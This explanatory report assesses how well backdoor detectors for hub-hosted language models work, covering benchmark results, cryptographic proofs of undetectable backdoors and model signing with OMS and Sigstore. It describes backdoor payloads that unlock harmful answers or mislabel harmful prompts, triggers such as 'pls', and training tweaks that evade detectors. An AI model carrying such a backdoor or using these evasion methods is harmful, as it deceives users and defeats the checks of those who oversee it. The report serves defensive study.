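Gentle and aggressive training defeat detectors in different ways. A detector that solves for the trigger treats a very low loss as a sign that it has found one. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after gentle training, so the detector would probably have dismissed the true trigger in the gently trained model even if its search had reached it. Aggressive training lowers the loss at the trigger but makes the model respond to almost nothing except the exact trigger, so the loss at nearby guesses doesn't guide the search toward it. It also changes the weights so much that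 their statistics no longer resemble those of the backdoored models the third detector learned from.

These settings were not very unusual. TrojAI's builders had poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples for their language models, so 0.5% is just below that range. Yan and colleagues suggest also training detectors on gently and aggressively trained models, which would probably help until attackers found another setting to vary.

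The experiments used one small model and backdoors that only changed a label. Detectors for chat models may have different weaknesses, and each change failed to make detection harder in a third of the comparisons. But PICCOLO also caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its 81% on the TrojAI models did not carry over even to another ordinary set of backdoors.

### What ToxScreen tested

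*ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues' collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, is much closer to the situation on a hub. It uses six chat models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The defender has only the weights and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, but does know which kind of behaviour to worry about.

There are four payloads. Some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, some adopt a strongly negative tone, and some are negative about one particular person. The simplest trigger is the token "pls". Others are a phrase that gives the year as 2027, names for Joe Biden, and a request written in the style of young internet users. When the payload is hostility towards a particular person, any discussion of that person acts as the trigger, so there is no suspicious word to search for.

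Some of these backdoors barely work, so missing them is weak evidence that a detector is unreliable. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on prompts without the trigger in brackets.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
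| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Strongly negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

No simple pattern explains the failures. The eight-billion-weight Llama model was the easiest to teach to answer harmful requests, but the hardest to teach to call such requests safe. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoors as high-quality, with high attack success rates, but several entries in this table don't fit that description.

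Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. A much simpler method, the token look-up, did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to their list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the payload. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The ranking clearly contains information, because random guessing would almost never put the right candidate first among 24,000. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A backdoor works if its trigger often produces the payload, and the look-up ranks candidates by how often they produce the payload. A trigger on the list is therefore almost bound to rank near the top if the backdoor works and few other candidates have the same effect. This makes Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up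 recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" weaker than it seems.

A real defender has to get the trigger onto the list of candidates. If a model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has about a 19% chance of containing any given token. The defender could instead try the whole vocabulary, but at 150 prompts per token, this would take about 19 million answers per model. That is a lot of compute, but it is possible. It would cover "pls" but miss a phrase of several tokens, unless part of the phrase was enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training, a position a real defender wouldn't know.

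Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find than this suggests. After the Llama model learned to respond to names for Joe Biden, it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried the names of a few American presidents would have noticed something odd even without guessing Biden.

### Finding a jailbreak instead

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it has learned to refuse. It needs no backdoor, because most models have inputs that get around their safety training. Someone searching for a backdoor trigger that unlocks harmful answers could easily mistake a jailbreak for one.

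The gradient searches in *ToxScreen* repeatedly ended this way. One of them looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". That objective doesn't favor a planted trigger over any other input that makes the model comply, so the search failed partly because of the objective the researchers chose.

Jailbreaks also obscured the look-up's results. In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median rate for the other candidates was 53%. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful prompts as safe only after the trigger, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. The trigger ranked first there too, a result Hughes and colleagues rightly call vacuous. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

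They suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is anomalous, and that a defender can treat this as a warning. This might work for a developer who knows how the model should behave, but it is a weaker signal on a public hub. When Li and colleagues tested an unmodified version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a popular open-weight model, it complied with 84% of harmful requests. Their backdoored versions complied with an average of 89% when the trigger was present. A defender who flagged every compliant model would have flagged the original, along with all the "uncensored" fine-tunes that people upload openly.

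Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They measured a quantity, σ₁, that reflects how strongly small changes to the input affect the way the weights produce a refusal. For each candidate c they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A trigger that bypasses the model's usual refusal process should give a low ratio. Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks but almost none of the planted triggers. This is promising, but the published comparison has only one averaged data point for triggers at each of the six model sizes. The method description also gives a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.80. The filter needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose the threshold.

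*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a very similar benchmark but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but that none reliably finds the backdoor and a search is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. The two accounts don't really conflict, because the look-up succeeds when the trigger is already on the list. The abstract's conclusion is the better guide for a defender who has no list.

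### Why a good score may not carry over

The people who build a benchmark choose which kinds of backdoor it includes. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 41 fixed-payload models, all trained to produce the same payload in response to the same trigger. The models differed in their architecture, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% detection rate is good evidence that the scanner can find that backdoor in many models, but little evidence of how many different backdoors it can find.

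Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the detector that searches for payloads, on three groups of their models. It found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors, while their own scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. On a fourth group, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT's developers had reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on their own collection. Detection rates and ROC-AUC aren't directly comparable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues judged the results worse than the original paper had claimed. This can happen without any cheating, because developers adjust a detector until it works on the models they have, most of which are their own.

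Attackers can also adjust to a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test backdoors, so it could not have been adjusted to fit them. The method recovered a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two small models. Khilar then changed the training as an attacker might after learning which part of the network the method examined, and the method recovered no trigger token from any of 16 backdoors. In the eight models where Khilar added random noise to mislead the scan, the backdoor still worked every time.

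Training a model to evade detectors can weaken its backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to imitate the original model on ordinary inputs while still responding to the trigger, which should leave fewer side effects for a detector to find. Backdoors that changed the model's tone mostly survived, with an average success rate of about 68%, excluding the eight-billion-weight models, whose general abilities had collapsed. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers had a success rate of about 9%, compared with about 39% in similar models trained without this constraint. The researchers measured whether the backdoors still worked, but not whether detectors missed them. A good benchmark would measure both, since a model that evades detection poses little threat if its backdoor no longer works.

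Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check the results, but it also lets attackers practise against it. TrojAI's sealed test sets reduced this problem but could not remove it, because the programme also published practice models of the same general kind as those in the tests.

Scores are hard to compare because defenders don't all have the same access. TrojAI's teams could practise on models similar to those in the test. In *ToxScreen*, the defender knows the payload to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to assume neither advantage. A score of 90% with a reference model could easily be less impressive than 50% without one. The same weights can also behave differently in different systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger may be the name of a tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several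 messages, so a test in a chat window can't certify a model for use as an agent.

### Nobody knows which hub models are clean

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing detectors on real models from a hub, but they wouldn't know which models had backdoors. If a detector flagged a popular model and nobody could trigger a backdoor in it, the result could be a false alarm or a real backdoor with an unusual trigger. If the detector passed the model, it might have missed a backdoor. Researchers usually treat well-known models as clean because nobody has found anything wrong with them. That is a reasonable assumption, but it is circular when the aim is to measure how often detectors find backdoors.

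Clean models can also look backdoored. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found what they call natural trojans, shortcuts that a model learns by accident. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are in fields, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. These false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. The evaluators tried to reduce them by making their models as accurate and robust as they could, which presumably also made the clean models easier to recognise as clean than those on a hub would be.

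The models on Hugging Face come from people with very different skills and budgets. Some are badly trained merges, some refuse every question with the same sentence, and some have odd behaviors that their makers never noticed. A detector could mistake any of these for a backdoor, and a benchmark whose controls are a few clean models without such quirks gives little idea of how often that would happen.

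### A hundred backdoors among three million models

Suppose that 100 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face contain a backdoored model. This number is invented, and treating every repository as a model is a simplification. Suppose also that a detector finds 88% of backdoors, the rate in Microsoft's test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

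P(backdoor | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A scan of the whole hub would give 88 true alarms and about 32,700 false ones, so only about one alarm in 373 would be real.

Microsoft's test on 13 clean models could not rule out a false-positive rate as high as 21%, far worse than 1%. At that rate, the scan would raise nearly 690,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 37,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would have to run the detector on roughly 111,000 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI produced fewer than 20,000 models, and about half of those had backdoors.

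ROC-AUC, the score that most benchmarks report, can hide this problem because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hub could use. For example, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 would catch about 72% of backdoored models at a threshold that flags 1% of clean models, but about 13% at a threshold that flags one clean model in 37,000. These figures assume that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width.

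The firm has only one model to check, but the same arithmetic applies. If the firm starts with the hub-wide odds of one in 32,700, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor to about one in 373, which may be too low to justify rejecting a useful model. If the account already looks suspicious and the firm puts the initial probability at 1%, the same alarm raises it to about 47%. The firm's conclusion from a detector should therefore depend heavily on what it already knows about the model's source.

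### Using an unreliable detector

Defenders of these tools could fairly reply that an alarm can prompt closer inspection without being treated as proof of a backdoor. In the example, the scan narrows 3.27 million models to about 32,800, which include 88 of the 100 backdoored models. A hub could start with the 1,000 most downloaded models, where a 1% false-positive rate would give about ten false alarms, which a few specialists could examine in detail.

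Specialists can check a flagged model more easily if the detector gives them something specific to examine. With only a score of 0.93, they have no idea where to look among eight billion weights. If the detector returns a candidate trigger, they can add it to a few hundred prompts and see what happens. They can dismiss most false alarms this way in minutes, provided that they would recognise the payload. Combining detectors may also help. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team. But the same accidental quirk may cause two detectors to make the same mistake, so a second detector adds less than it would if their errors were independent.

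This is a good argument for scanning, which would probably find careless attackers. Scanning works much less well against an attacker who has tested a model against the public detectors before uploading it. Such a model would get a low score and go to the bottom of the list, where nobody would look. A user who saw that the hub had scanned it might even trust it more.

### What would make a benchmark convincing?

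One group should choose the triggers and payloads and another should build the detectors, with neither seeing the other's work before the first test. A separate team should then receive each detector and try to beat it. The results would show how many backdoors the detector still found, how well those backdoors still worked, and how much effort the evasion took. A detector that can be beaten only with a month of skilled work could still be very useful.

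To show that a detector is reliable, a benchmark would need backdoors that vary in strength and in how they were trained. A collection with only a few triggers should count as a few backdoors, even if researchers have planted them in hundreds of models. The benchmark should also give separate results for each level of access, including that of the firm, which has a single file, no trusted original and no idea what the payload might be.

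The most expensive part of the benchmark would be the many thousands of clean models it needs, including clumsy merges, quantized copies and fine-tunes with strange but harmless behavior. Nobody can prove that models taken from a hub are clean, but researchers could commission ordinary developers to make new ones from documented data, then secretly poison some of those models. If the shared base model already had a backdoor, the unpoisoned models would have it too. Researchers could reduce this risk by using several unrelated base models or by training small ones from scratch, though small models may not behave like the ones people download.

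## Is there a theoretical limit to finding backdoors?

A benchmark measures how a detector performs only on the backdoors it includes. A mathematical proof can show that a detector catches every backdoor of a certain kind, or that no detector can. Researchers have proved results of both sorts since 2022. The negative results are real limits, but they depend on unproven assumptions, and the strongest results cover models quite unlike those on a hub.

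*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret backdoor key that lets it get whichever decision it wants on any application by changing the application very slightly. It could sell this service to applicants by telling each of them how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request.

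The cooking assistant had one trigger word for everybody, but here someone with the key can turn any application into a trigger by altering its digits. The altered digits look like any others.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the company's model from one trained honestly. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possible key, for example, would eventually work but takes far too long to count as efficient.

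### A trigger that nobody else can forge

A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which lets anyone check them. Someone with only the public key can recognise a genuine signature every time but cannot make one.

A backdoored model can check whether each input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the original model would. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

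A defender who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any unusual behavior. At a common level of security, guessing one takes around 2^128 attempts. At a million attempts a second, that would take about 10^25 years, compared with 66 years for the three-token search described earlier. Choosing queries cleverly wouldn't help much, since any method that triggered the backdoor much faster would also be a much faster way to forge signatures.

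This works for any model, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, so the assumption is about as safe as an unproved assumption can be. The backdoor also stays secure if triggered inputs leak. Someone who sees a hundred triggered loan applications still can't produce another, whereas anyone who learns that "lighthouse" triggers the cooking assistant can use it as often as they like.

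Testing a model through its answers alone therefore can't rule out every backdoor, however many questions the tester asks. This matters most to people who use a model over the internet. But the firm has the weights, and this construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads them. If the firm recognised the check, it could reject the model without finding an input that passed.

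Such a backdoor might be hard to recognise, however. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, and they think an attacker could plausibly disguise one in some cases. They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training changes neither the network nor any backdoor in it, though a firm that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

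### When the defender can read every weight

The paper's stronger result concerns a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Training sets only the final weights, which combine that layer's outputs into a decision.

The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when generating the random numbers. These contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, and anyone who knows the direction can change an input to flip the decision. To everyone else the numbers look random. For one type of network, distinguishing them from honestly generated ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on such problems. For the other type, the claim rests on the assumption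 that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a slight excess of variation that involves only a few of many variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) sets out to build the lattice version. But in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a serious weakness in that version. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker no power that other people lack.

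Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction for deep networks that avoids this weakness. The attacker has a secret list of numbers and can add it to any input to create a different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. This could make an image-comparison system match two quite different pictures.

Even a defender with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish this model from an honest one. Such a defender could find the matching pairs, but honest models of this type contain them too, and the only difference is that the attacker knows where one is. Finding a pair therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

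The proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. Language models usually learn their first layer during training, so the result doesn't apply to them as they stand. The backdoor is also much narrower than one that makes a model praise a chosen subject or leak a password.

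### Do the proofs extend to models that people download?

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing such a limit for image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They start with an ordinary trained classifier, add a faint pattern to some of its weights, and cover the pattern with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean copy with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

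Researchers tested backdoors in three model architectures on three image datasets. On one dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time with every architecture. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where zero means random guessing.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy clean copy, not with the file that the original developer released. A defender who had that file could see that the weights had changed. Honest uploaders don't normally add this noise either, so a hub that could recognise it might refuse models that contain it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a model that does its job and has no planted trigger. That definition is sensible, but a hub can tolerate rejecting some harmless models.

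Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In theory the noisy clean copy classifies every image as the original does, so a defender who knew the original's accuracy could treat a large drop as a warning.

The main result so far for language models is in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). It relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The paper uses a version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, no efficient analyst can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

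Kalavasis and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any network that its developers obfuscate before release, even from someone who reads the weights. An attacker could hide the loan model's trigger in the last digits of a number, but text has no equivalent, so for language models the researchers also assume there is a way to conceal a message inside ordinary-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. A backdoored model hidden this way would probably also stand out on a hub. The proof shows that it looks like an honest obfuscated model, but hardly anyone uploads those.

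### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a single input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this easier task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center and were interested in backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that might behave well in training and badly elsewhere.

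The attacker chooses a clean function f with yes-or-no outputs and a distribution of inputs. An input x*, drawn at random from that distribution, serves as the trigger. The attacker then builds a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong output on x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must decide which pair it is.

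The trigger has to be random for the game to be meaningful, because an attacker who could choose it might make the clean and backdoored functions so symmetrical that the defender would have no basis for calling one of them the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this kind can give every possible combination of answers. For straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper it is three, because some sets of three points can be divided in every possible way but no set of four can. The defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

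max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. If it isn't, some attacker can hold the defender close to a coin toss.

To win, the defender collects the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs and uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no inputs whose outputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs, and the chance of error is provably at most about 1.5%.

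This guarantee is of little use for a large neural network. If the network's VC dimension were about eight billion, roughly the number of weights in the firm's model, ε would have to be far below one in eight billion.

The prediction method in this proof also takes impossibly long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch it reaches. Only about one random input in a million follows any particular branch of 20 questions, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs tends to involve a long branch. The defender can count the questions asked about each input and flag those that reach a long branch. In a tree with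 1,000 branches, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs would reach a branch of 20 or more questions, so false alarms would be rare.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing once the functions can be arbitrary programs of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, then obfuscates a version that gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The defender can't find the special case in the obfuscated code and can't work out the right answer to compare against.

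Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this, although a trained network may well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. Information about how a model was made can therefore settle whether it has a backdoor when examining the finished model can't.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

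*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except that someone has rigged it to give the wrong answer to 38 + 47. A user who wants that sum can pick a random number, say 20, and ask for 38 + 20, then 47 − 20, and then the sum of the two results, 58 + 27. The program gives the correct answer, 85, because the user never asked for 38 + 47. The user doesn't need to know which sum was rigged, or whether any was.

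The same approach works for a model when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 measurements, and true prices are very close to a weighted sum of them. To check one house, the defender generates two random houses that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their prices to estimate the price of the first house. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each random house on its own looks like any other, so an attacker couldn't have corrupted the model's prices for many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

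This method needs no correct prices to learn from, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of measurements. But the basic version magnifies errors. It can guarantee a price within $20,000 only if both the model's prices and the true prices lie within $10 of the weighted sum for nearly all houses. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true prices is random. Other versions handle polynomials, or produce a complete clean model when the correct answers depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree.

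All of these methods make assumptions about the true answers and the distribution of inputs, but none assumes the attacker is honest. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The output is then practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

An earlier proposal, in the 2022 paper, was to add noise to each input and average the model's answers. This stops a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers for all similar inputs. Using random houses avoids this problem because they needn't resemble the house in question.

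Nobody knows a comparable rule for open-ended text. The right way to boil an egg doesn't follow from the answers to two random questions, so the firm can't use this method to remove a backdoor from its language model. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

### From the theorems to the backdoors that attackers plant

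The theorems in the 2022 paper show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor in the models they cover. The paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if it means that detectors are useless. Antivirus software catches many viruses, even though computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus.

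Researchers have planted backdoors in language models mostly by training them on poisoned examples, which can leave traces such as memorised triggers. The 2022 paper says that poisoning the data would probably not meet its definition of undetectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggered examples from the others, and a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it.

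Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With the cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

This helps a developer who has already caught a backdoor in action and collected examples. It doesn't help the firm much, because the firm has no triggered examples and doesn't know whether any exist. Kaneko says explicitly that the result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a model has one. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights, which Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 and anyone who uploads a model is free to do.

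Finding backdoors with simple triggers doesn't refute the theorems. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests, but nobody had designed those to be cryptographically hard to find. A detector that reliably caught lattice-based backdoors would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Few attackers currently need cryptography to hide a backdoor. Yan and colleagues found that training an ordinary backdoor more gently or more aggressively than usual can be enough to evade a detector.

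## What does a cryptographic signature on a model prove?

If the firm can't rule out a backdoor by examining the weights, it can still try to find out whose weights they are by checking the model's cryptographic signature, which takes a few minutes at most. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the signer is honest or knows what the model does.

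### From files to a signed list

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security, publishes OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes how it works.

The signing program first computes a hash of each file in the model. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. An attacker would need around 2^256 attempts to make a different file with the same hash, so in practice the hash identifies the file. Hashing the firm's 4-gigabyte download at 500 megabytes a second would take about eight seconds.

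Next, the program writes the name and hash of each file into a list called a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Users can check the signature with the matching public key. The program saves the manifest and signature, along with any certificate needed to check them, in a small separate file called a bundle. The developer distributes the bundle with the model, whose files are unchanged.

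A user who wants to verify the model runs a program that checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each downloaded file, and compares it with the listed one. Verification succeeds only if

Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = true, and hash(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every listed file i

where hᵢ is the hash in the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately, though simpler, would let people mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template that had a known flaw, and every file would still have a valid signature. A single signature over the whole list of hashes prevents this. Listing the hashes individually also has advantages, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. A computer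 can hash several files at once, and a user who needs only one of the formats in a repository can verify just that format's files.

### What happens when one file changes

Suppose a developer signs a model made up of four files, and someone later adds a hidden instruction to its chat template. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
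|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 |
| Configuration | 02bd…91 | 02bd…91 |
| Tokenizer | e85f…3c | e85f…3c |
| Chat template | 4a90…d7 | b316…08 |

If an attacker replaces the template in a signed model, verification fails even though the weights haven't changed. The attacker could write the new template's hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could instead sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the user would notice the substitution only by checking that the key is the developer's. The scheme therefore depends on the user knowing whose signature to expect.

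In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2, a model with two billion weights, and verified it successfully. Red Hat then deleted the configuration file and ran the verification again, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". An interrupted download would have produced the same result, so a failure shows that the copy differs from what was signed, but not that anyone meant harm.

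A model can also change after a successful check. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes this problem with a different kind of check. A Hugging Face library for image models checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps, and an attacker who changed the repository during a gap of about 0.3 seconds could get past the check. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026.

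### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets signers choose how users learn who owns a signing key. The simplest option is a bare public key, which the developer publishes somewhere users already trust. Another option is a certificate, which links the key to a name, such as a company's. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, can sign the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to that company. A developer can also issue its own certificate, but strangers then have no independent confirmation of the name.

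Signing a model usually involves a key that the developer must keep secret for years. Anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, avoids the need to protect a key for years by using each key for only a few minutes.

A developer who signs with Sigstore logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and soon expires. The developer's software signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. A user can still verify the signature years later, because the log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

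The log also lets a company look for signatures it did not authorise, but someone at the company has to be watching, and the log records a signature without preventing it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* is therefore a little optimistic when it suggests that this keeps a rogue employee from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the signer identity they expect, such as an email address, and the login service that confirmed it. Developers no longer have to guard a key for years, but they do have to guard their login account, because someone who takes it over can sign as its owner.

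### Who signs models?

The chip company NVIDIA runs a model catalogue called NGC. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signatures.

NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. To know whether they are the files Meta released, a user would need a signature from Meta or would have to trust that NVIDIA had checked.

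NVIDIA also instructs users to download its public certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful firm would save the certificate, confirm it through another channel, and use the saved copy from then on.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. Uploaders don't have to do anything, and low effort is probably necessary if most models are ever to have signatures. But the case study calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so it isn't evidence that every model on Kaggle has a signature.

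Hugging Face offers signed commits, which are easy to confuse with signed models. Git, which records commits, controls who can upload them but doesn't check the author's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that anyone can label a commit as Elon Musk's. Users can prevent this by signing their commits with a personal key, and the site marks those commits as verified.

A signed commit shows who made a particular change. Its signature is stored in the repository's history, which most people don't download with the model. An OMS signature covers a complete set of files, and people can copy it with those files to any other site or machine.

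Checking a signed commit without relying on Hugging Face is also difficult. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the hub did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to use the site's own interface to see which signatures were valid. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find the keys and learned that Hugging Face had no feature for this. It may have added one since.

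Few model repositories on Hugging Face had signed commits when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any. By comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of about 5.9 billion commits in a large collection of public code. The figures aren't strictly comparable because one counts repositories and the other counts commits, but signing was clearly much rarer on Hugging Face.

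No one seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can add an OMS bundle to a repository like any other file. But in April 2025, Red Hat still described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility, and the hub doesn't appear to have announced it since.

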